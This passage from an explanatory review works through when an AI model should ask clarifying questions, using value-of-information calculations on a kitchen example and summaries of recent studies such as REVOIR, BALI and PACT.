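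They also tried keeping the model's guess but choosing the prior's width from the data. Harm here means the increase in log-loss over a standard prior with a variance of 1. In a test where the true effects were random, so that the guess was bound to be wrong, choosing the width from the data cut the harm about four-fold, and the mixture roughly halved what remained. The four-fold figure depends on the baseline, because neither method did any measurable harm compared with a standard prior with a variance of 4. When the guess was good, a width chosen from the data did slightly worse than the model's own.

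The average of 20 answers from the models was no closer to the truth than a single answer. The models' errors had correlations of about 0.9 or higher across repeated answers, rewordings of the question, and the two companies' models. This is partly because the models tended to report how each feature relates to the outcome by itself, when the regression needed its effect with the other features held fixed.

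Treating those answers as independent evidence made things much worse. On the diabetes data, ranges that should have contained the true effects 90% of the time contained them 76% of the time with one answer and 10% of the time with 20 answers. In the kitchen example, the same mistake would be to ask for prior A ten times and multiply the answers. The person would then have to take 41 soup-like actions before soup became the most likely goal. Averaging the ten answers would leave prior A unchanged. A second language model would probably overrate coffee too, so it is a poor choice for the second prior.

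### Weighting the model by its track record

An assistant that works for weeks can also check how well the language model has been predicting. Pershin, Golovanov and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration-Gated LLM Pseudo-Observations for Online Contextual Bandits*, tried this with a program that recommends one of five news articles and learns from whether the user clicks. After each recommendation, GPT-4o-mini predicts how the user would have responded to the other four. The program learns from those predictions too, but gives each of them less weight than a real observation:

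w = λ × exp(−η × E)

E is a running average of the model's squared prediction error, λ is the highest possible weight, and η controls how quickly the weight falls as errors grow.

| Method | Missed clicks in 100 rounds |
|---|---|
| No language model | 32 |
| Language model, constant weight of 0.1 | 26 |
| Language model, weight based on its errors | 33 |
| Language model, constant weight, generic prompt | 35 |

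The 19% improvement came from the constant weight, while the version that tracked errors did slightly worse than using no language model. The wording of the prompt mattered more. Asking how likely the user was to click each article worked much better than asking what reward each option would have produced. Pershin and colleagues ran each version only once, so a difference of a few clicks could be due to chance.

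They blame the formula for giving a useful model too little weight. But with their settings of λ = 0.3 and η = 10, the errors they report, 0.05 to 0.08, give weights of 0.13 to 0.18, which are higher than the constant 0.1. A more basic problem may be that E doesn't compare the model with a baseline. About 38% of rounds included an article the user would click, and these articles made up roughly 8% of all those shown. Predicting 8% for every article would give an average squared error of about 0.07, so an error in the reported range doesn't show whether the model's predictions contain any information about the user.

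A mixture makes that comparison automatically. After each breakfast, the assistant can multiply each prior's weight by the probability that prior gave to what the person wanted, and use the new weights the next morning. If prior A starts with a weight of 0.8 and a uniform prior has the rest, one soup breakfast lowers prior A's weight to 0.14, and it then takes three coffee breakfasts to bring it back above 0.8. Carrying the weights over makes sense only if unusual tastes last from one day to the next.

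## Asking before acting

Tempering and mixing make the assistant less confident in its first guess, but it is still guessing. It could usually find out in a few seconds by asking the person what she is making. However, questions interrupt people, and at breakfast most people would answer "coffee", which the assistant could probably have guessed.

The standard way to decide is to compare the cost of a question with its value of information, the expected improvement in the assistant's later decision from getting an answer. Suppose the right breakfast is worth +1, a wrong one −1, and a question costs 0.1. Suppose also that the person's answer fully reveals her goal. If the assistant's most probable goal has probability p, acting on it immediately is worth

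p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1

With an answer, the assistant always makes the right breakfast, which is worth 1. The value of information is therefore 1 − (2p − 1) = 2(1 − p). This is more than 0.1 whenever p is below 0.95, so the assistant should ask whenever its top goal is less probable than that. For other payoffs, it should ask when

p < 1 − cost of the question ÷ (benefit of right help + harm of wrong help)

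If a wrong breakfast does four times as much harm, the threshold rises from 0.95 to 0.98.

### Why a confident assistant doesn't ask

Prior A gives coffee 0.90, so the assistant asks before the person has done anything. Under prior B, it takes much longer.

| Soup-like actions, prior B | Probability of coffee | Value of information | What the assistant does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.990 | 0.02 | makes coffee |
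| 3 | 0.987 | 0.03 | makes coffee |
| 5 | 0.967 | 0.07 | makes coffee |
| 6 | 0.923 | 0.15 | asks |

For someone who wants soup, an answer at the start would turn a breakfast worth −1 into one worth +1, a gain of 2. The assistant uses prior B to calculate the gain and gets 0.02. The error that makes it guess coffee also makes it calculate almost no benefit from asking, so a designer can't rely on questions to correct a badly overconfident prior.

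The designer has to weaken the prior before the assistant will ask. Tempering prior B with α = 0.5 lowers the probability of coffee to 0.87 and raises the value of information to 0.25. Mixing prior B with a uniform prior at ε = 0.2 instead lowers the probability to 0.84 and raises the value of information to 0.32. In both cases, the assistant asks at once.

If coffee really is right 99% of the time, the questions aren't worth asking. Over 100 mornings they carry a total penalty of 10 and prevent one wrong breakfast, a benefit of only 2. But if coffee is right only 75% of the time, as in the 200 recorded breakfasts, the same questions prevent 25 wrong breakfasts, a benefit of 50. The decision to ask should therefore depend on the measured hit rate, and asking is worthwhile only when that rate is below 95%, as before.

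A designer who doesn't know the hit rate can have the assistant ask only when the person does something surprising. The prior-predictive check detects a conflict after two soup-like actions, four actions before the assistant would ask under the untreated prior B. The table shows the net gain over making coffee for everyone, assuming that waiting for two actions has no penalty.

| Policy, over 100,000 mornings | Prior B is accurate | Goals are as common as in the 200 breakfasts |
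|---|---|---|
| Ask after two soup-like actions | −300 | +4,000 |
| Ask everyone | −8,000 | +40,000 |

Asking after a surprise does little harm if prior B is right, but if prior B is wrong, it gains only a tenth as much as asking everyone. It is a reasonable policy while the designer collects data.

### Simulating the answer

The calculation is easy in the kitchen example because there are four goals and the answer is complete. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) extends it to open-ended requests with a method called REVOIR. One of its tests uses ambiguous questions, such as who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, a film with several versions.

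REVOIR first has a language model write five guesses, called belief particles, about what the user means. The model scores each guess from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation. The scores, rescaled to add up to one, are the assistant's belief. The model then writes five possible questions. For each question, it simulates the reply a user would give under each guess, updates the belief, and estimates how good its final answer would then be. REVOIR asks the best question if its expected result, minus the penalties for asking, is better than that of answering immediately.

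The scores include no separate prior for how common each meaning is, and they rarely produce extreme beliefs. For the leading guess to reach 0.95, the other four would have to score about half a point in total. The lack of extreme beliefs probably protects REVOIR from the kind of overconfidence in prior B, but because of it, these experiments don't show how the rule performs with a confident wrong prior.

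The second test, ADAPT, is closer to the kitchen example. An assistant prepares meals in a simulated home for users with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. The table shows the percentage of preferences each method satisfied.

| Method | Familiar users | New users | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 27.5 | 28.6 | 0 |
| Fine-tuned to ask | 44.1 | 42.9 | about 10 |
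| Always asks | 52.1 | 50.8 | 22 |
| REVOIR without examples | 51.5 | 49.5 | 2 |
| REVOIR with examples | 58.8 | 56.0 | 2 |
| Knows the preferences | 65.5 | 65.5 | 0 |

REVOIR satisfied 13 to 15 percentage points more preferences than the fine-tuned policy while asking about a fifth as many questions. Its prompt uses the familiar users' preference profiles as examples, so the 56% for new users is the fairer figure.

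How REVOIR represents its beliefs matters as much as its rule for asking. The versions in the table track each possible preference separately. When REVOIR tracked a handful of complete preference profiles instead and had no examples, it satisfied only 33% to 36% of preferences, about the same as an ordinary prompted model that asked a similar number of questions.

### Letting the person correct the assistant

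An assistant can also learn by acting and being corrected. Suppose the person in the kitchen stops the assistant as it reaches for the coffee, and she still gets her soup, but the delay and irritation reduce the value of the outcome by 0.3. A wrong start is then worth 0.7 instead of −1, and asking is worthwhile only when the top goal's probability is below 0.67. The tempered and mixed versions of prior B both put that probability above 0.67, so the assistant should start the coffee under either one.

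Correction also works when the assistant is so confident that it never asks. The person can stop it on the first morning, however sure it is that she wants coffee, as long as she is nearby, notices the mistake and is willing to speak up.

When REVOIR estimates the value of acting, it takes into account that the user may correct it. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues ran the ambiguous-question test on Llama 3.1 8B with and without allowing corrections. Under one of the more generous limits on message length, allowing corrections cut REVOIR's questions from 5.2 to 2.4 per conversation. Users made 1.2 corrections, so the combined total was still lower, at 3.6, and the answers were slightly better. With a method that asks until its uncertainty falls below a fixed level, allowing corrections raised the number of questions from 3.9 to 9.9, and users also made 2 corrections.

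REVOIR saves computation by estimating the chance of a correction as one minus the weight of its leading guess. When the assistant is confident, this estimate is therefore close to zero, even if the guess is wrong.

Language models played the users in all of these tests. As a check, nine people from a university read logged conversations and judged whether the final answer would have satisfied them. They agreed with the simulated user in 72 of 89 cases. They were more lenient overall, but the simulated user had accepted 7 of the 15 answers they rejected. These results give the simulation some support, but nobody has tested whether REVOIR's questions suit people who are trying to get something done.

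### Confidence thresholds and their limits

A simpler method is for the assistant to keep asking questions until its confidence passes a fixed threshold. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared this method with the value-of-information rule in *Value of Information*, using guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping. They tuned the threshold separately for each task and each penalty for asking, while their rule needed no tuning. The rule matched or beat the best tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

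A single confidence threshold can't suit both guessing games, because the right level of confidence depends on the stakes. Naming the right animal earns 1 point, and naming the right disease earns 10. If a wrong guess earns nothing, and each question deducts 0.05 points but reveals the answer, the assistant should keep asking until it is 95% sure of the animal or 99.5% sure of the disease.

The rule did less well when the penalty for asking questions was high. The table shows Gemini 2.5 Flash's average score on the two guessing games combined, after subtracting this penalty.

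| Cost per question | Value-of-information rule | Best tuned alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0.00 |

When each question carried a penalty of 0.20, the best policy was never to ask. The rule allowed that too, so it must have overestimated how much its questions would help. This is probably because it uses the language model's own probabilities, which Dong and colleagues found were less accurate for diseases than for animals. They also gave every question the same penalty, and they leave measuring the actual effort of answering to future research with users.

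BALI, the method behind the cooking robot of Ghose and colleagues, measures uncertainty with entropy, which is zero when one goal is certain and highest when all goals are equally likely. The robot asks when

−Σ P(goal) × ln P(goal) > C(t) × ln(number of plausible goals)

C(t) is the penalty for interrupting. It jumps to a maximum after each question, then falls steadily to a minimum, so that the robot doesn't ask several questions in a row.

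With four goals and C(t) at 0.25, an assistant using this rule would ask immediately under prior A and under either corrected version of prior B. Under the uncorrected prior B, it wouldn't ask until the seventh soup-like action, so the rule has the same weakness as the value-of-information rule when the prior is overconfident. The rule also doesn't account for the stakes, so the assistant may ask about a detail that wouldn't change how it helps.

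BALI's questions were still useful. In 967 simulated cooking sessions averaging 23 steps, the robot asked roughly two questions per session. The share of steps at which its top guess was the right dish rose from 57.5% to between 75% and 79%, depending on the language model. The simulated cooks never changed their minds or made mistakes. Ghose and colleagues also ran three trials with members of their research group. These showed that the system works on a physical robot, but three trials are too few to measure how much the questions help.

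### What to ask

So far, the kitchen assistant has asked a question whose answer identifies which of the four goals the person has. "Do you want coffee?" is less useful. If the person says no under prior B, the probability of porridge becomes 0.79 and that of soup only 0.01, so the assistant makes porridge. It expects this question to be worth 0.016, almost as much as the 0.020 for a complete answer, because it assigns soup such a low probability.

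A good question has to offer unlikely goals as well as likely ones. For example, "Coffee, porridge, toast, soup or something else?" includes soup, an unlikely breakfast, and "something else" lets someone making risotto say so. If the list would be long, "What are you making?" is better. If a language model writes the options, the designer should check that they aren't all breakfasts the model already rates as likely.

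The person also has to be able to answer the question. Someone improvising with leftovers may not know what the dish will be, but she can say whether she wants a saucepan or a mug. *Asking What Matters* (2026), a study of requests for software changes, treats whether the user can answer as a separate requirement from whether the information would help. It also warns that extra questions can waste the user's effort and fill the model's prompt with details it can't use.

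A designer can train a model to ask better questions. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, rewarded a small model according to how much each answer raised the probability of the user's true goal. Their simulated user revealed information only in response to specific questions, so the model couldn't earn rewards with vague ones. On customer-service tasks, the agent succeeded 15.4% of the time without questions. The trained model raised this to 17.8% with 1.3 questions per task. Before training, the same model asked 4.2 questions per task and lowered success to 14.9%.

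This reward might also help with the confident assistant. Because the reward depends on what the simulated user really wants, a question that reveals an unexpected goal earns a high reward during training even if the model thought the question pointless. Deng and colleagues did not test this, and it would work only if the training examples included enough simulated users with unusual goals.

### How far to trust the answer

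Answers to an assistant's questions can be unreliable because the person is vague or the assistant misunderstands a clear reply. *CAPTURE* (2026) studies how to tell real changes in a user's preferences from corrupted memories. It proves that asking is worthwhile only if the assistant's current chance of being wrong exceeds the chance that the answer is wrong plus the penalty for asking. The proof assumes that errors are equally likely in both directions and that the assistant acts on whatever answer it receives.

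In the kitchen, the assistant loses 2 points for a mistake and 0.1 for a question, so asking a question is as bad as a 5% chance of a mistake. If 10% of answers are wrong, the assistant should ask only when the probability of its top goal is below 0.85. It still asks with the mixed version of prior B, but no longer does with the tempered version.

An assistant that treats the answer as one more piece of evidence can end up ignoring it. Suppose the wrong 10% of answers are spread evenly over the other three goals. Someone who wants soup is then 27 times as likely to say "soup" as someone who wants coffee, so the answer counts as much as three soup-like actions. Under prior B, coffee is still ahead by 367 to 1, so the assistant makes coffee even though the person asked for soup. Coffee still leads by nearly 4 to 1 after tempering, but soup leads by 1.6 to 1 after mixing.

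The designer should therefore distinguish vague answers from wrong ones. "Whatever you think" gives the assistant almost no information, so it should not change its probabilities. A clear answer such as "soup" should override the prior, and the assistant can repeat it back to catch a mishearing. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR with a simulated user who gave a dismissive reply 20% of the time. REVOIR did not account for such replies, but it still gave better answers than the other methods when its first answer was final.

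### Left to themselves, models rarely ask

A designer might tell the language model to ask when it is unsure, instead of calculating anything. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, found that recognising an ambiguous request doesn't lead models to ask about it. They gave ten models 1,000 questions, more than half of them ambiguous. When asked to judge whether a question was ambiguous, most of the models identified 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. When given the questions to answer, the models asked for clarification at most about 5% of the time. Adding relevant Wikipedia passages to the prompt made them ask even less.

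Those models, which include GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old. They also often called clear questions ambiguous, so if they had asked for clarification each time, many of their requests would have been unnecessary. Newer models ask more, but still not often. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer for users who leave out some of their requirements. On tasks that involved finding information, GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23% of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 12%, while no other model asked in more than 5%.

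Only 24% of the 609 questions the agents asked across all tasks were about something the user had left out, and 53% were about something the user had already said. Even relevant questions didn't always help. In one task, an agent asked which year the user meant, and all four simulated users said 2025 or 2026, but the website had data only for 2024.

Models also tend to ask late. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) tested three models on office tasks with missing details. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When they did ask, GPT-5.2's first question came on average 43% of the way through the task, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's came 50% of the way through. By then, an assistant would probably have already acted on its guess about what the person wanted.

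More reasoning doesn't seem to make a model ask more questions. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 mini asked very few at its higher reasoning settings, apparently because it used the extra reasoning to work on its answer.

Asking can make a large difference. In *LHAW* (2026), which removes details from tasks that need several steps, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 47% of one set within three attempts when it couldn't ask, and 78% when it could. But on a set of programming tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained nothing from asking, while GPT-5.2 gained 22 percentage points. Models that asked selectively tended to gain more from each question. A designer is therefore better off using a separate program to calculate when to ask, and the language model to write the question.

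### One question for many mornings

An answer is more useful if the assistant can use it again. Suppose prior B is accurate, each person wants the same breakfast every day, and the assistant would otherwise never discover its mistake. A question on the first morning then saves an average of 0.02 on every morning that follows, so it is worth asking if the assistant will help the same person for more than five mornings. If the assistant would learn from its first mistake anyway, the question saves only 0.02 in total and isn't worth asking.

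*PACT* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied this kind of long-term help with simulated people and homes. Each day has twelve steps, and at each one the robot can ask about the person's general intention or about the specific task before it helps. It stores the answers and the results for later days. Versions that could ask were generally more accurate at identifying what people needed than versions that couldn't. Two versions trained to decide when to ask were among the most accurate, and they asked less often than versions that relied on prompts.

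They score each method by its clarification utility:

clarification utility = accuracy ÷ (1 + questions per step)

This score penalizes questions heavily. An assistant that always asks and is always right scores 0.5, while one that never asks and is right 75% of the time scores 0.75. With the kitchen's payoffs, the first earns 0.9 per morning and the second 0.5. A designer should therefore set the penalty for asking to suit the task before using a score like this to compare methods.

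He and his colleagues point out that past answers become less reliable when the person or the home changes. The assistant should ask again if someone else is in the kitchen, or if the person's actions start to contradict her earlier answers.

### What a question does to the person's attention

*Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested how questions affect the people who answer them. In the study, 180 participants used an assistant for everyday decisions, such as choosing earbuds or finding an apartment. For half of them, the assistant asked two questions about their preferences before each recommendation. Each participant saw three recommendations, two of which broke a requirement in the participant's instructions.

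| | Without questions | With questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reading the recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Accepted a correct recommendation unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a faulty recommendation unchanged | 39% | 52% |

People who answered questions felt better understood and were more satisfied. Only 17% said that answering took extra effort, which suggests that a couple of relevant multiple-choice questions can be easy to answer. But people who answered questions also checked the result less carefully. They were most likely to miss an error on a topic the assistant had asked about, accepting 60% of recommendations with that kind of error and 43% of those with an error elsewhere.

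The faulty recommendations always matched the preferences people had just given, which may be why people were reassured. The experiment can't separate that effect from the effect of being asked. The decisions were also hypothetical, and people might check more carefully when spending their own money.

These results matter for an assistant that relies on corrections as a backup. If the person in the kitchen has said she can't eat dairy, and the assistant then asks what kind of soup she wants, she may be less likely to notice if it adds cream. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the system itself make extra checks on the topics it has asked about, and show which requirements it has checked and which it has only assumed.

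### When to watch, wait or start something reversible

Watching the person's next action takes no effort on her part, but it is useful only if that action could change the assistant's decision. At the start of the morning under prior A, no single action can make another goal more probable than coffee. Watching one action before deciding is therefore worth 0, while a complete answer is worth 0.2.

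After four soup-like actions, the probability of coffee is 0.50 and of soup 0.45, and the next action often decides between them. Waiting to see that action is now worth 0.34, if the delay does no harm. A complete answer is worth 1.0, so the assistant should still ask unless the burden of a question exceeds the 0.66 difference, as it might if she is on the phone or carrying a hot pan.

Waiting also makes sense when help isn't urgent and the person's goal will soon be obvious, but not when she will finish the task in a few actions.

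The assistant can often do something useful without knowing the goal. BALI scores each action against every goal still under consideration and adds up the scores, which favours steps that several dishes share. In the kitchen, heating water helps with coffee, porridge and soup, and wastes little if she wants toast. The assistant should still ask her before chopping the last of the carrots.
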